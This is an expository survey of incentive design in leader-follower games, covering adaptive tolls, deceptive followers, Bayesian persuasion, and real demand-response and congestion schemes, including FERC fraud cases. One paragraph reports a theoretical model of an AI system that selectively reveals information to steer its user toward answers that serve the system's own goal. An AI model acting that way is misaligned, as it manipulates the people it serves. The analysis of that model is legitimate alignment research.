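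Suppose a factory chooses its output $x$ at a private cost of $(x-4)^2$, and the output does $x^2$ of harm to its neighbours, so the marginal harm is $2x$. With no charge, the factory produces 4 and the marginal harm is 8. Each time the factory responds, the leader moves its charge per unit a quarter of the way towards the current marginal harm. The charge rises from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5, approaching 4, while output falls from 4 to 3, 2.5 and 2.25, approaching 2. An output of 2 minimises the sum of the private cost and the harm, and the leader can reach it without knowing the factory's private cost.

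The leader has to change the charge more slowly than the followers adapt, so that the leader reacts to their settled behaviour. An earlier paper, *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022), uses the same two timescales and covers games with a few large players and games with a continuum of tiny ones. The scheme suits a leader that wants to minimise the followers' total cost and can measure the harm each one does. In many games this harm depends on the other followers' private costs, and estimating it from the followers' actions alone is still an open problem.

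Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, take a different approach for followers that plan many steps ahead. Each follower solves its own Markov decision process, and the leader offers side payments for particular actions in particular states. They turn the followers' planning problems into one constraint, which requires each follower's plan to be worth as much to it as its best plan. The algorithm then improves the payments and the plans together in small steps. The effect of changing a payment is simple to calculate, because raising it benefits a follower in proportion to how often the follower collects it.

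A leader that adjusts its payments in small steps can get stuck at a choice that isn't the best one. In one example, follower 1 changes its destination for a payment of 1 and follower 2 for a payment of 2. The leader earns 5 if one of them changes and 6 if both do. It nets 4 by paying only follower 1, 3 by paying only follower 2 or both, and 0 by paying neither. The algorithm can stop at any of these four choices. If the leader is paying nothing, offering 0.1 lowers its payoff, because the offer costs money and changes neither follower's plan. In a simulation with two robots on a grid, the leader's final payoff was 0.07, 1.75 or 8.94, depending on the plans from which the algorithm started.

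Wei and colleagues assume that the leader knows the followers' rewards and how their actions change the state, and that followers break ties in the leader's favour. They leave unknown rewards to future work. The leader therefore needs a model of such followers from another source before it can use the method.

### A follower that looks ahead

Followers that know the leader is learning have a reason to mislead it. Suppose the follower in the worked example has $t = 1$ and the leader starts with slope 2. The follower can play 6.25 in the first round, as a follower with $t = 1.5$ would, which raises its cost from 25 to 29.7. If the leader then fixes the slope at 4/3, the follower plays 3.85 in every later round at a cost of 23.1, saving 1.9 each time. By the third later round, the total saving exceeds the 4.7 lost in the first.

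A follower with $t = 1.5$ recovers its initial loss sooner. It loses 3.1 by playing 5 in the first round, but it keeps slope 2 and is better off by 3.1 in every later round.

Either type of follower gains from pretending to be the other only after it stops. If the type 1 follower kept acting as type 1.5 under slope 4/3, it would play 5 and its cost would be 25, the same as if it had been honest. A leader that never stops updating is therefore harder to fool, but a follower can still exploit it. If the leader sets each slope from the previous round's response alone, a type 1 follower that alternates between the two types' behaviour has an average cost of 26.4, so it does better by being honest. A type 1.5 follower that does the same has an average cost of only 24.0, and the leader's average cost is 5.8.

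In games where the leader can commit only to an action or to a random choice among actions, a follower can gain by always behaving exactly as another type would. The leader then learns the best strategy against a type it is not facing. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) gave this behaviour its name.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets the follower imitate any payoffs, including those of a type that does not exist. In the paper's example, the leader earns 1 if it plays Top and the follower plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The follower earns a fixed amount from Right, while Left earns it 1 if the leader plays Bottom and nothing if the leader plays Top. If the fixed amount is 0.1, the leader can play Top up to 90% of the time and the follower will still choose Left. The leader then earns 0.9 and the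 follower 0.1. But if the follower acts as though Right were worth 0.99, the leader can play Top only 1% of the time before the follower switches to Right. The follower then earns 0.99 and the leader 0.01.

Birmpas and colleagues proved that, by faking its payoffs, the follower can induce any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most the leader can guarantee whatever the follower does. This is the inducible region with the roles reversed. The follower makes every other commitment look bad for the leader, just as a leader deters deviations by threatening the follower. The follower can compute the fake payoffs in polynomial time, and the leader cannot detect the deception by looking for inconsistencies because the follower's behaviour fits those payoffs perfectly.

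These results give the follower unlimited freedom to pretend. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, asked how the damage grows with the amount of pretending. Their leader estimates the follower's type from noisy observations of its actions and puts the estimate into an affine rule. The follower has a budget $C_T$ for the total squared deviation from its short-sighted best response over $T$ rounds. They found that the leader's regret, measured by its extra cost, is of order

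$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T, T\}\}.$$

If the follower never pretends, the leader loses only about $\log T$, which is usual when learning from noisy data. If the follower's budget for pretending grows in proportion to $T$, so does the leader's loss, and the average loss per round does not shrink to zero.

This bound holds for every estimator. A leader that could accurately tell two similar types apart would give one of them a reason to imitate the other, and a follower that imitates well produces the same observations as the type it imitates. A simple estimator that averages the types implied by past actions matches the bound up to a constant factor, without knowing the follower's budget.

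A follower that misrepresents its type can even help the leader. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which a crude estimator puts the type at 46% of its true value, while the follower wants the leader to believe it is three times the true value. A small amount of manipulation raises the estimate to 48% and lowers the leader's regret by about 0.3%, but a larger amount raises the regret. The leader would gain far more by correcting its estimator than by relying on the follower's manipulation.

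### Making deception unprofitable

A follower that pretends accepts a loss now for a gain later, so pretending appeals less to a follower that cares less about the future. Let $\delta$ now be the follower's discount factor. If the leader fixes its rule after one round, the type 1 follower pretends only if $\delta$ is above about 0.71. The leader can deter followers that are more patient by waiting longer before it acts on what it has seen. The table shows how long it must wait in the worked example to make pretending no longer worthwhile.

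| Follower's $\delta$ | Delay that deters type 1 from acting as type 1.5 | Delay that deters type 1.5 from acting as type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
| 0.9 | 14 rounds | 22 rounds |
| 0.99 | 370 rounds | 459 rounds |

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turned this into a general method. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything that happens from $D$ rounds later onwards is worth at most $\delta^D/(1-\delta)$ to the follower today. A follower whose action cannot affect the leader before then will not sacrifice more than that amount. To keep the sacrifice below $\varepsilon$, the leader needs a delay of about

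$$D = \frac{1}{1-\delta}\,\log\frac{1}{(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 70 rounds if $\delta = 0.9$ and 922 if $\delta = 0.99$. The follower may still try to mislead the leader by choosing responses slightly worse than its best, so the leader also needs a learning algorithm that tolerates such responses.

The simplest way to add the delay is to run $D$ copies of the algorithm in turn, so that each handles only every $D$th round. This can multiply the leader's regret by $D$. Haghtalab and colleagues do better by having the leader choose its actions in batches and learn from each batch. For a security game with $n$ targets, their regret grows roughly as $n\left(\log T + \frac{1}{1-\delta}\right)$, so the follower's patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. If the leader does not know $\delta$, it can run several copies with increasingly long delays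 and combine their results, but patience then multiplies the regret again. *Learning to Lead* (2025) also uses delay, for a leader that initially knows neither its own rewards nor the follower's.

### When the follower is as patient as the leader

All of these methods need a follower that is less patient than the leader. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) proved that a seller who posts a price to the same buyer in every round cannot avoid this requirement. Suppose the item is worth 1 to the buyer. Refusing a price of 0.9 costs the buyer 0.1 now, but if the refusal persuades the seller to charge 0.5 from then on, the buyer saves 0.4 in every later round. According to the survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020), a seller facing a sufficiently patient buyer loses an amount proportional to the number of rounds. If the buyer discounts geometrically, the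 seller can learn from a first phase of varied prices and then settle on one. The buyer loses little by lying about prices close to its true value, but a buyer that lies often also has to refuse some prices well below that value.

A leader that knows the game can always secure its one-round Stackelberg payoff in the repeated game by making the same commitment each round. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) shows that in some games a leader that has to learn the follower's payoffs can get little more than half of that amount, even if it can commit.

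In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) studied two equally patient players who each choose a learning algorithm for the whole repeated game. If only one player knows the game, there is always a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms that gives the informed player its Stackelberg payoff. But they constructed a game in which no equilibrium gives the uninformed player its Stackelberg payoff. Either the informed player's actions reveal too little, or they reveal enough but the uninformed player cannot exploit what it learns, because if it did, the informed player would switch to an algorithm that kept it ignorant.

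This result does not apply to every game. When neither player knows the game fully, the less informed one sometimes does better because it can learn faster. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that earlier successes in learning from interaction depended heavily on at least one player not acting in its own long-term interest. The point applies to leaders as well as followers. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) notes that a leader may earn more than its Stackelberg payoff against a follower that runs its own learning algorithm.

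Before trying to learn a patient follower's objective, the leader should work out what that knowledge is worth. In the two-type contract, it is worth only 0.3 per round. The leader can forgo that amount, offer the same menu every round and commit to ignoring the follower's earlier choices, which leaves the follower no reason to misrepresent its objective.

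## Can the leader steer by controlling information instead of payoffs?

Every scheme so far changes what the follower's choices cost it. A leader that knows something the follower doesn't can instead change what the follower expects those choices to cost. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much a leader can gain this way. The leader, called the sender, commits to a rule for revealing facts. The follower, called the receiver, knows the rule, sees what it reveals, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then does what is best for itself. The leader makes no payments or threats. In most of this literature, the players maximise payoffs instead of minimising costs.

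### The prosecutor and the judge

In their example, the leader is a prosecutor and the follower is a judge. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge's payoff is 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so the judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's payoff is 1 for any conviction. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must by law report the results in full.

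With no investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to a conviction in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, this gives:

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Chance of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
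| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though he knows that 70% are innocent. The prosecutor has made no false statement, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works. The judge's verdicts are right in 70% of cases, which is no better than acquitting everyone.

A judge who sees evidence of guilt is indifferent between the two verdicts, so the 60% depends on the optimistic convention about ties. A cautious prosecutor could let the investigation point to 29 innocent defendants instead of 30. The judge would then strictly prefer to convict, and the prosecutor would lose only one conviction.

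### The concave envelope

The judge's belief rises to 0.5 in 60% of cases and falls to 0 in the other 40%, and $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. In general, if a message that leads to belief $\mu_s$ has probability $\tau_s$, and $\mu_0$ is the prior, then

$$\sum_s \tau_s\,\mu_s = \mu_0.$$

The follower's beliefs must average to the prior because a rational follower can't expect evidence to move its belief in a particular direction. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only restriction. The leader can produce any set of beliefs that averages to the prior by sending message $s$ in state $\omega$ with probability $\mu_s(\omega)\,\tau_s/\mu_0(\omega)$. For example, when the defendant is innocent, the leader sends evidence of guilt with probability $0.5 \times 0.6/0.7 = 3/7$.

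The leader can therefore choose the beliefs directly. Let $v(\mu)$ be its payoff when the follower holds belief $\mu$. For the prosecutor, $v$ is 0 below 0.5 and 1 at or above it. If a rule splits the prior into two beliefs, the leader's expected payoff is the height at the prior of the straight line joining the corresponding points on the graph of $v$. The leader's highest possible expected payoff is the value at the prior of the concave envelope $V$, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below $v$. For the prosecutor, $V(\mu) = 2\mu$ up to 0.5 and 1 beyond it, so $V(0.3) = 0.6$.

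The leader does best to reveal nothing if $v$ is concave and everything if $v$ is convex. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. The politician wants the policy to equal the social optimum $\omega$, while the lobbyist wants it to equal $\alpha\omega + (1-\alpha)\omega^*$, where $\omega^*$ is a fixed and more extreme policy. The lobbyist commissions a fully revealing study if $\alpha$ is above 1/2 and no study if it is below. The value of $\omega^*$ doesn't affect this choice, because no study can change the average policy.

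### Signalling games in control

Control theorists study the same problem with continuous quantities. Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2015), in *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria*, mention sensors in an electricity grid that report false measurements to influence a controller. In their basic model the leader knows a number $m$ and the follower chooses $u$. The costs are

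$$J_L = (m - u - b)^2, \qquad J_F = (m-u)^2,$$

so the leader wants the follower's action to be $b$ lower than the follower does.

A committed leader reveals everything. The follower's best response to any message is the average of $m$ given that message, so its errors average zero and the leader's expected cost is $\mathbb{E}(m-u)^2 + b^2$. The leader can't reduce $b^2$, but it can reduce the first term to zero by revealing $m$.

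Without commitment, the leader would understate $m$, and the follower would allow for this. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that the leader can then convey only which of several intervals $m$ falls in. Sarıtaş and colleagues extended this to any distribution of $m$ and showed that the follower's possible actions must be more than $2|b|$ apart. Suppose $m$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and $b = 0.1$. The leader can credibly convey at most whether $m$ is above 0.7, and the follower plays 0.35 or 0.85. The leader's cost rises from 0.01 to about 0.041 and the follower's from 0 to about 0.031, so both would be better off if the leader could commit.

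The committed leader does distort its message if its bias varies and the follower can't see it. Sayin, Akyol and Başar (2016), in *Strategic Control of a Tracking System*, study a leader that knows two normally distributed quantities, $x$ and $\theta$. The follower wants its estimate to be close to $x$, while the leader wants it to be close to $x + \theta$. Suppose the two are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the leader sends $y = x + \alpha\theta$. The follower's best estimate of $x$ is $y/(1+\alpha^2)$, which gives the leader an expected cost of

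$$2 - \frac{1 + 2\alpha}{1 + \alpha^2}.$$

This is lowest at $\alpha = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2 \approx 0.618$.

| Leader reveals | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| $x$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x + \theta$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x + 0.618\,\theta$ | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Akyol, Cédric Langbort and Başar had already proved that no rule of any other form does better in this Gaussian case.

### Repeated persuasion

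In Sayin and colleagues' repeated version, $x$ and $\theta$ drift over time and the follower remembers earlier messages. If both quantities are equally persistent, old messages add nothing to the latest one, and the leader uses the same $\alpha$ at every stage. Otherwise the leader has to consider how the current message will help the follower later. In their ten-stage example, planning ahead lowered the leader's total cost only from 3.891 to 3.887.

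Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2017) found in *Dynamic Signaling Games with Quadratic Criteria under Nash and Stackelberg Equilibria* that linear rules may stop being optimal when the leader has several quantities to report. They also found that repetition alone doesn't replace commitment in the model with a fixed bias $b$. An uncommitted leader's messages are still coarse in the last stage, whatever happened earlier.

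A leader that cares about its reputation with future followers does somewhat better. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) describes a seller who knows whether each item is good. A third of the items are good, and customers buy only if an item is at least 50% likely to be good. A seller who could commit to a recommendation rule would recommend all the good items and half the bad ones, and sell two thirds of the stock. In a single sale without commitment, customers ignore the seller and buy nothing.

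Suppose instead that the seller meets a long series of customers, who can see all past recommendations and reviews. They believe a recommendation only if a lie would cost the seller as much in future sales as it earns now. Lies bring no net gain, so the seller's average profit is at most what it earns on the good items, or 1/3 per item. If one review in ten is wrong, customers sometimes punish an honest seller too, and profit falls to about 0.30.

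Best and Quigley's remedy is a rating site that publishes only "good" or "bad", tests the seller's record over long periods, and hides the date of the next test from customers. The seller can then get close to the full 2/3. Customers who know less about the past can judge only the seller's average behaviour, so they tolerate the occasional lie that the best rule requires.

### Information compared with payments

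*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) contrasts persuasion with mechanism design. An information designer chooses what the players know and takes the game as given, while a mechanism designer does the reverse.

Persuasion saves the leader money, but it can't always achieve as much as payments. At a belief of 0.3, convicting instead of acquitting lowers the judge's expected payoff from 0.7 to 0.3, so a prosecutor with no investigation would need a bribe worth 0.4 for each conviction. The investigation gets convictions in 60% of cases without a bribe, but no investigation can get them in 100% of cases, as bribes could. Persuasion also achieves nothing if the leader has no relevant facts to reveal, as in the worked example of the earlier sections, where the follower already knows everything that affects its cost.

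A leader whose penalties are limited can use information to deter more violations. Kamenica describes a model by Edward Lazear in which police decide how predictable to make their speed traps. Suppose 20 officers each cover one mile of a 100-mile road, speeding is worth 1 per mile to a driver, and the fine is 3. If the officers choose their miles at random each day, the expected fine is 0.6 per mile and drivers speed everywhere. If they always patrol the same 20 miles, drivers slow down only there. The police do best by announcing that all the patrols will be somewhere within a particular 60 miles. The expected fine there is 1 per mile, just enough to deter speeding, so drivers obey the limit on 60 miles instead of 20. The announcement helps because the fine is fixed and there are too few officers, whereas a leader that can make up for rare checks with heavier penalties has no reason to give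 the follower clues about them.

### When the requirements fail

The prosecutor's scheme leaves no margin for error about the judge's prior. If the judge starts from 0.29 instead of 0.30, evidence of guilt raises the belief only to 0.488, and the conviction rate falls from 60% to zero. But an investigation that points to only a third of the innocent defendants persuades any judge with a prior of at least 0.25, and it lowers the conviction rate only to 53%. For the Gaussian games, *Quadratic Signaling with Prior Mismatch at an Encoder and Decoder* (2021) gives examples in which the players have different priors and a nonlinear rule beats every linear one.

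A follower with its own sources of information is harder to persuade. Suppose the judge can run a separate test that is right 60% of the time. If the prosecutor doesn't know about the test, the conviction rate is only 30%, because half the time that the judge sees evidence of guilt, the test points to innocence and the judge acquits. A prosecutor who knows about the test can get 50% by raising the judge's belief in guilt to 0.6, which is high enough that a contrary result won't change the verdict. If the test is right 80% of the time, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve is about 43%.

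The follower must also believe that the leader is using the rule it announced. If the judge can't check how the investigation works, the prosecutor will make it point to guilt every time, and the judge will ignore it. But partial proof can be enough. Suppose the announced rule binds with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the prosecutor always reports guilt. With $\rho = 0.8$, the prosecutor can announce a rule that reports guilt for only 2/7 of innocent defendants, and the false reports made when the rule doesn't bind raise the total share to the usual 3/7. This works down to $\rho = 4/7$, below which persuasion fails completely. Kamenica and Gentzkow list institutions that supply the proof, such as public registers of clinical trials and the legal duty of American prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused.

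A rival source of information can eliminate the leader's advantage. Suppose a defence lawyer can commission a further investigation after seeing the prosecutor's result. If the judge's belief in guilt is 0.5, the lawyer can almost always bring it just below 0.5 by accepting a small chance of proving guilt. More generally, a belief of $\mu$ above 0.5 leads to a conviction with probability of only about $2\mu - 1$. This makes $v$ convex, so the prosecutor does best by revealing everything, which leads to a conviction 30% of the time.

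The judge could get the same result alone by committing to convict only on conclusive evidence, which would make the judge the leader. *Information Bargaining* (2025) argues that a sender's advantage comes partly from proposing first and reports supporting results from simulations with two language models.

A follower who knows more than the leader can persuade the leader by choosing what to reveal. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) model an AI system that knows a string of bits and wants its user to guess as many 1s as possible, while the user wants to guess correctly. They prove that if the system reveals information in the way that best serves its own goal, the user's expected score is at most 1.5 times what the user could get by guessing from the prior.

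### Do people respond as the theory predicts?

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested the theory on 384 students, who each played 25 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. The sender first chose a public rule for what to say about each colour. This rule determined the message with a known probability. Otherwise, the sender could secretly revise the rule after seeing the ball. Senders could lie in half the sessions, and in the rest they could only tell the truth or withhold the colour.

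The table shows how informative the senders' messages were in the last ten rounds, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of a receiver who follows Bayes' rule. The correlation is 0 for useless messages and 1 for full disclosure.

| Chance that the rule binds | Lying allowed: predicted | Lying allowed: observed | Withholding only: predicted | Withholding only: observed |
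|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment made senders who could lie more informative and senders who could only withhold information less informative. But fully committed senders should reveal the same amount whether or not they can lie, and banning lies more than doubled their informativeness. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", in which some senders behave as though their rule did not bind them. Receivers also made mistakes. With full commitment and lying allowed, the correlation between the ball's color and their actual guesses was only 0.22.

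A leader should therefore expect to gain less from a subtle rule than the concave envelope implies. The problem remains with language models. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models in the judge's role roughly follow Bayes' rule but deviate from it in predictable ways, even when the prompt asks for Bayesian updating.

Best and Quigley cite a 2002 rule that required American brokerages to publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. After the rule was introduced, the share of "Buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42%, and stock prices began to respond more strongly to each one. These changes fit their model of coarse public records, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

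### Is it honest?

The prosecutor designed the investigation so that half the defendants the judge convicts are innocent. Someone could object that this is deception, even though every statement in the prosecutor's report is true. One reply is that the leader can always choose full disclosure, and will do so whenever $v$ is convex, as the lobbyist with $\alpha$ above 1/2 does. Another is that a follower who updates correctly can't lose on average by listening.

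The reply shows that persuasion can be honest, but it gives the prosecutor no reason to be honest, because full disclosure would halve the conviction rate. Reputation is a better reason for honesty. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Honestly Dishonest*, found that a sender who can commit only through repeated interaction can achieve optimal persuasion only if honest reporting is optimal. The seller who depends on reviews gains nothing by recommending bad items as well as good ones, and its customers do best when it tells the whole truth.

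## How have incentive schemes worked in electricity, traffic and supply chains?

Electricity companies, city governments and manufacturers usually use prices to try to steer people and firms they cannot command. Some of their schemes have run for years, with control groups or detailed records that show how real followers respond.

### Electricity prices that follow the cost

In the basic model, an electricity company announces a price for each hour and households then decide how much to use. To make households take its costs into account, the company should charge what it costs to supply one more unit in that hour, but few companies do. Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020), in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, report that wholesale prices stay below $60 per megawatt-hour most of the time but jump above $1,000 at critical peaks. Yet in 2018 more than 94% of American households paid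 the same price at every hour. During a critical peak, a household that pays 15 cents for a kilowatt-hour is using power that costs more than a dollar wholesale.

Fowlie and colleagues analysed a randomised trial that Sacramento's municipal utility ran from 2011 to 2013. The utility invited some households to join a plan with higher prices at peak times, and enrolled others automatically but let them opt out. 20% of the invited households joined, while more than 90% of those enrolled automatically stayed. Households that stayed but would not have volunteered made up over 70% of the sample, and they cut their peak use about half as much as volunteers did. For every 100 households, the invitation therefore saved as much as 20 volunteers would, and automatic enrolment saved about as much as 55 would (20 volunteers, plus 70 others who each saved half as much).

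In Sacramento, a household's choice had almost nothing to do with how much it stood to save, although designers who use a participation constraint assume that followers weigh up the scheme. Fowlie and colleagues think inattention best explains this, and that ignoring the choice may even have been rational. A designer who assumed that households were paying attention would have worked on the price and overlooked the default, which nearly tripled the effect.

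Attention may also help to explain why two Norwegian schemes had very different results. Garnache, Hernæs and Imenes (2025), in *Demand-Side Management in Fully Electrified Homes*, sent households a text message the day before the afternoon price was due to rise tenfold. Consumption fell by 15.3%, which nearly eliminated the afternoon peak. *Replication and Extension of Households' Demand Flexibility* reanalysed a randomised trial of ordinary hourly prices with 3,746 households in the winter of 2020–21 and confirmed a cut of only 2.92% in peak hours. The schemes differed in both the size of the price change and the warning, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these two factors.

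A price that reflects only part of the leader's cost can increase the other parts. *Mind the Peak* (Ovaere and Vergouwen, 2025) compared households in Flanders on different tariffs and found that real-time prices raised household peak demand. Those prices encourage people to use power when it is cheap to generate, even if the local cables are heavily loaded. A separate charge on each household's peak reduced peak demand by 1–3%.

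Companies can also pay customers to use less electricity than expected when the grid is under stress, an approach known as demand response. In *Critical Peak Rewards*, Bernard, Metcalfe and Schein (2026) studied a British programme using a sample of 2.7 million customers. They kept 119,999 as a control group and encouraged random groups of the others to sign up. Over 16 events in the winter of 2023–24, customers who joined because of the encouragement cut their demand by 23.1%. The system operator paid an average of £2,325 per megawatt-hour saved, roughly eight times what households then paid for the same amount of electricity.

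### Paying for savings that never happened

A programme of this kind has to estimate what the customer would otherwise have used, called the baseline. With a baseline of $b$, actual use of $q$ and a rate of $p$, the customer receives

$$p\,(b - q).$$

Each extra unit costs the customer $p$ in lost payment, as if the company had raised the price by $p$. The payment is an affine incentive with the right slope as long as $b$ stays fixed. But companies usually calculate $b$ from the customer's own past consumption, so a customer who looks ahead can raise $b$.

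Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, joined a programme run by New England's grid operator in 2007. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets out the programme's rules in its *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013). The operator set a new participant's baseline by averaging the power the participant drew from the grid in each hour of its first five business days, then updated the baseline daily. It left out any day on which it had accepted the participant's offer to cut consumption.

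The mill made some of its own electricity. Shortly before 7 a.m. on each of the five days, it turned a generator down by 3 megawatts and bought the missing power from the grid, which raised its grid consumption from about 16 megawatts to about 19. At 6 p.m. it turned the generator back up. Afterwards it ran the generator normally and offered to reduce its grid consumption on almost every working day at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The offers were below the market price, so the operator nearly always accepted them, and the baseline hardly changed. The mill's normal consumption of 16 megawatts therefore counted as a reduction of about 3. The operator paid $5,015 for the first day.

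Rumford Paper, another Maine mill, used the same method on a larger scale, as FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes.

| | Lincoln | Rumford |
|---|---|---|
| Generation cut while the operator set the baseline | 3 MW | 30–40 MW |
| Cost of replacement power | $10,000 | $120,000 |
| Total paid for reductions that never occurred | $445,901 | $3,336,965 |
| The mill's share | $379,016 | $2,836,419 |
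| Civil penalty | $5 million | $10 million |

Both mills eventually admitted the facts, but neither admitted nor denied fraud. Leaving aside the risk of a penalty, their strategy was the best response to the operator's payment rule as written. The rule let each participant influence its own baseline and then choose when to freeze it by making low-priced offers. In February 2008 the minimum offer rose from $50 to $121, so that offers would succeed less often and baselines would adjust. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), the operator last accepted an offer from Lincoln on the second-to-last day of the old minimum.

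The penalties came late and were reduced. Rumford was bankrupt by 2013, and FERC settled for $3,036,419, the mill's gains plus $200,000. Lincoln settled in 2016, when it was already liquidating its assets and unlikely to pay in full. FERC also assessed penalties of $7.5 million against the consultancy behind Rumford's plan and $1.25 million against its managing member, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013). A follower deciding whether to cheat would have to discount the official penalty for the delay and the possibility of its own bankruptcy.

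Other companies did not need a real participant. RTO Insider describes Ketchup Caddy, a firm that used a random number generator to find customer accounts on a utility's website and registered customers for demand response on false pretences. It sold 211 megawatts of promised reductions in one annual auction, then 303, then 372. Nobody noticed because the regional grid operator, MISO, never ordered a reduction in those years and required only mock tests. Even rare random checks can deter cheating, but Ketchup Caddy turned out to face no real ones. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025* (2025) lists a settlement with Voltus, another demand-response company, over customers registered without their knowledge or consent. Voltus agreed to pay about $18 million, again without admitting or denying the violations.

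In the largest case, PJM, which runs the grid for more than 67 million Americans, paid for lasting cuts in electricity use from products such as efficient appliances. American Efficient bought sales records from retailers and claimed the savings as its own. FERC gives the example of a $10,619 refrigerator for which the company paid Home Depot 15 cents. In some years, about a third of the capacity it sold in a given market came from products that shops had sold before signing any agreement with it. FERC concluded that the programme was not designed to cause any savings beyond those that would have happened anyway, a requirement known as additionality.

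American Efficient collected about $500 million from PJM over roughly a decade. In April 2026, FERC (2026) ordered it to repay $410 million and fined it $722 million. The company denies wrongdoing, according to E&E News' *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine*. PJM and MISO had already decided to stop buying energy efficiency in these markets, according to Mondaq's *What Regulators Can't See*. Their decision removes the opportunity for fraud but also ends payment for genuine savings.

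### Pigou's two roads

The standard example of a congestion toll goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between two roads. The long road always takes 20 minutes. The short road takes 20 minutes if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. Without a toll everyone takes the short road, because it is never slower, and every journey takes 20 minutes. If a share $f$ takes the short road, the average journey takes

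$$20f^2 + 20(1-f)$$

minutes, which is lowest at $f = 1/2$. Half the drivers then need 10 minutes and half need 20, for an average of 15.

A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for the delay they cause everyone else. One more car on the short road adds 0.02 minutes to the journey of each of the $1000f$ drivers already there, or $20f$ minutes in total, which is 10 minutes at the best split. If the toll is worth 10 minutes to a driver, the short road's 10-minute journey plus the toll is equivalent to 20 minutes, the same as the long road, and the drivers divide evenly.

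With the toll included, every driver still loses the equivalent of 20 minutes, so the entire gain goes to whoever collects the money. Drivers benefit only if the leader spends the revenue on something they value, which may be one reason people resist tolls so strongly even where tolls would cut traffic.

The leader also has to convert minutes into money. Brown and Marden, in *Social Coordination in Unknown Price-Sensitive Populations*, asked what happens when it doesn't know the rate. Let $\beta$ be the number of minutes a driver would spend to save a dollar, and let the toll on the short road be $20\mu f$ dollars, where the leader chooses $\mu$. Drivers divide so that the two roads cost the same:

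$$20f + \beta\,(20\mu f) = 20, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{1}{1+\beta\mu}.$$

The best choice is $\mu = 1/\beta$. Suppose the leader knows only that $\beta$ lies between 1 and 10, so drivers value their time at between $60 and $6 an hour. The table gives the average journey in minutes.

| Toll designed for | True $\beta = 1$ | True $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| No toll | 20 | 20 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 15 | 18.3 |
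| $\beta = 3.2$ | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| $\beta = 10$ | 18.3 | 15 |

A toll designed for the wrong end of the range loses two thirds of the benefit. If the toll is too high, only one driver in eleven uses the short road, and if the toll is too low, only one in eleven leaves it. Brown and Marden proved that the safest choice is to design for the geometric mean of the two extremes, here $\sqrt{1 \times 10} \approx 3.2$.

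The result covers networks in which delay rises linearly with traffic and drivers would use every route without tolls. On these networks, a leader who knows drivers' sensitivity $\beta$ exactly can set tolls that guarantee the optimum. If the leader knows $\beta$ only to within a factor of ten, the safest toll guarantees a total travel time within about 9% of the optimum. Without tolls, it can be a third above the optimum. The safest toll always beats no toll, so uncertainty about $\beta$ is no reason to abandon tolls. The proof assumes that all drivers have the same $\beta$, but real drivers vary.

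### Tolls in four cities

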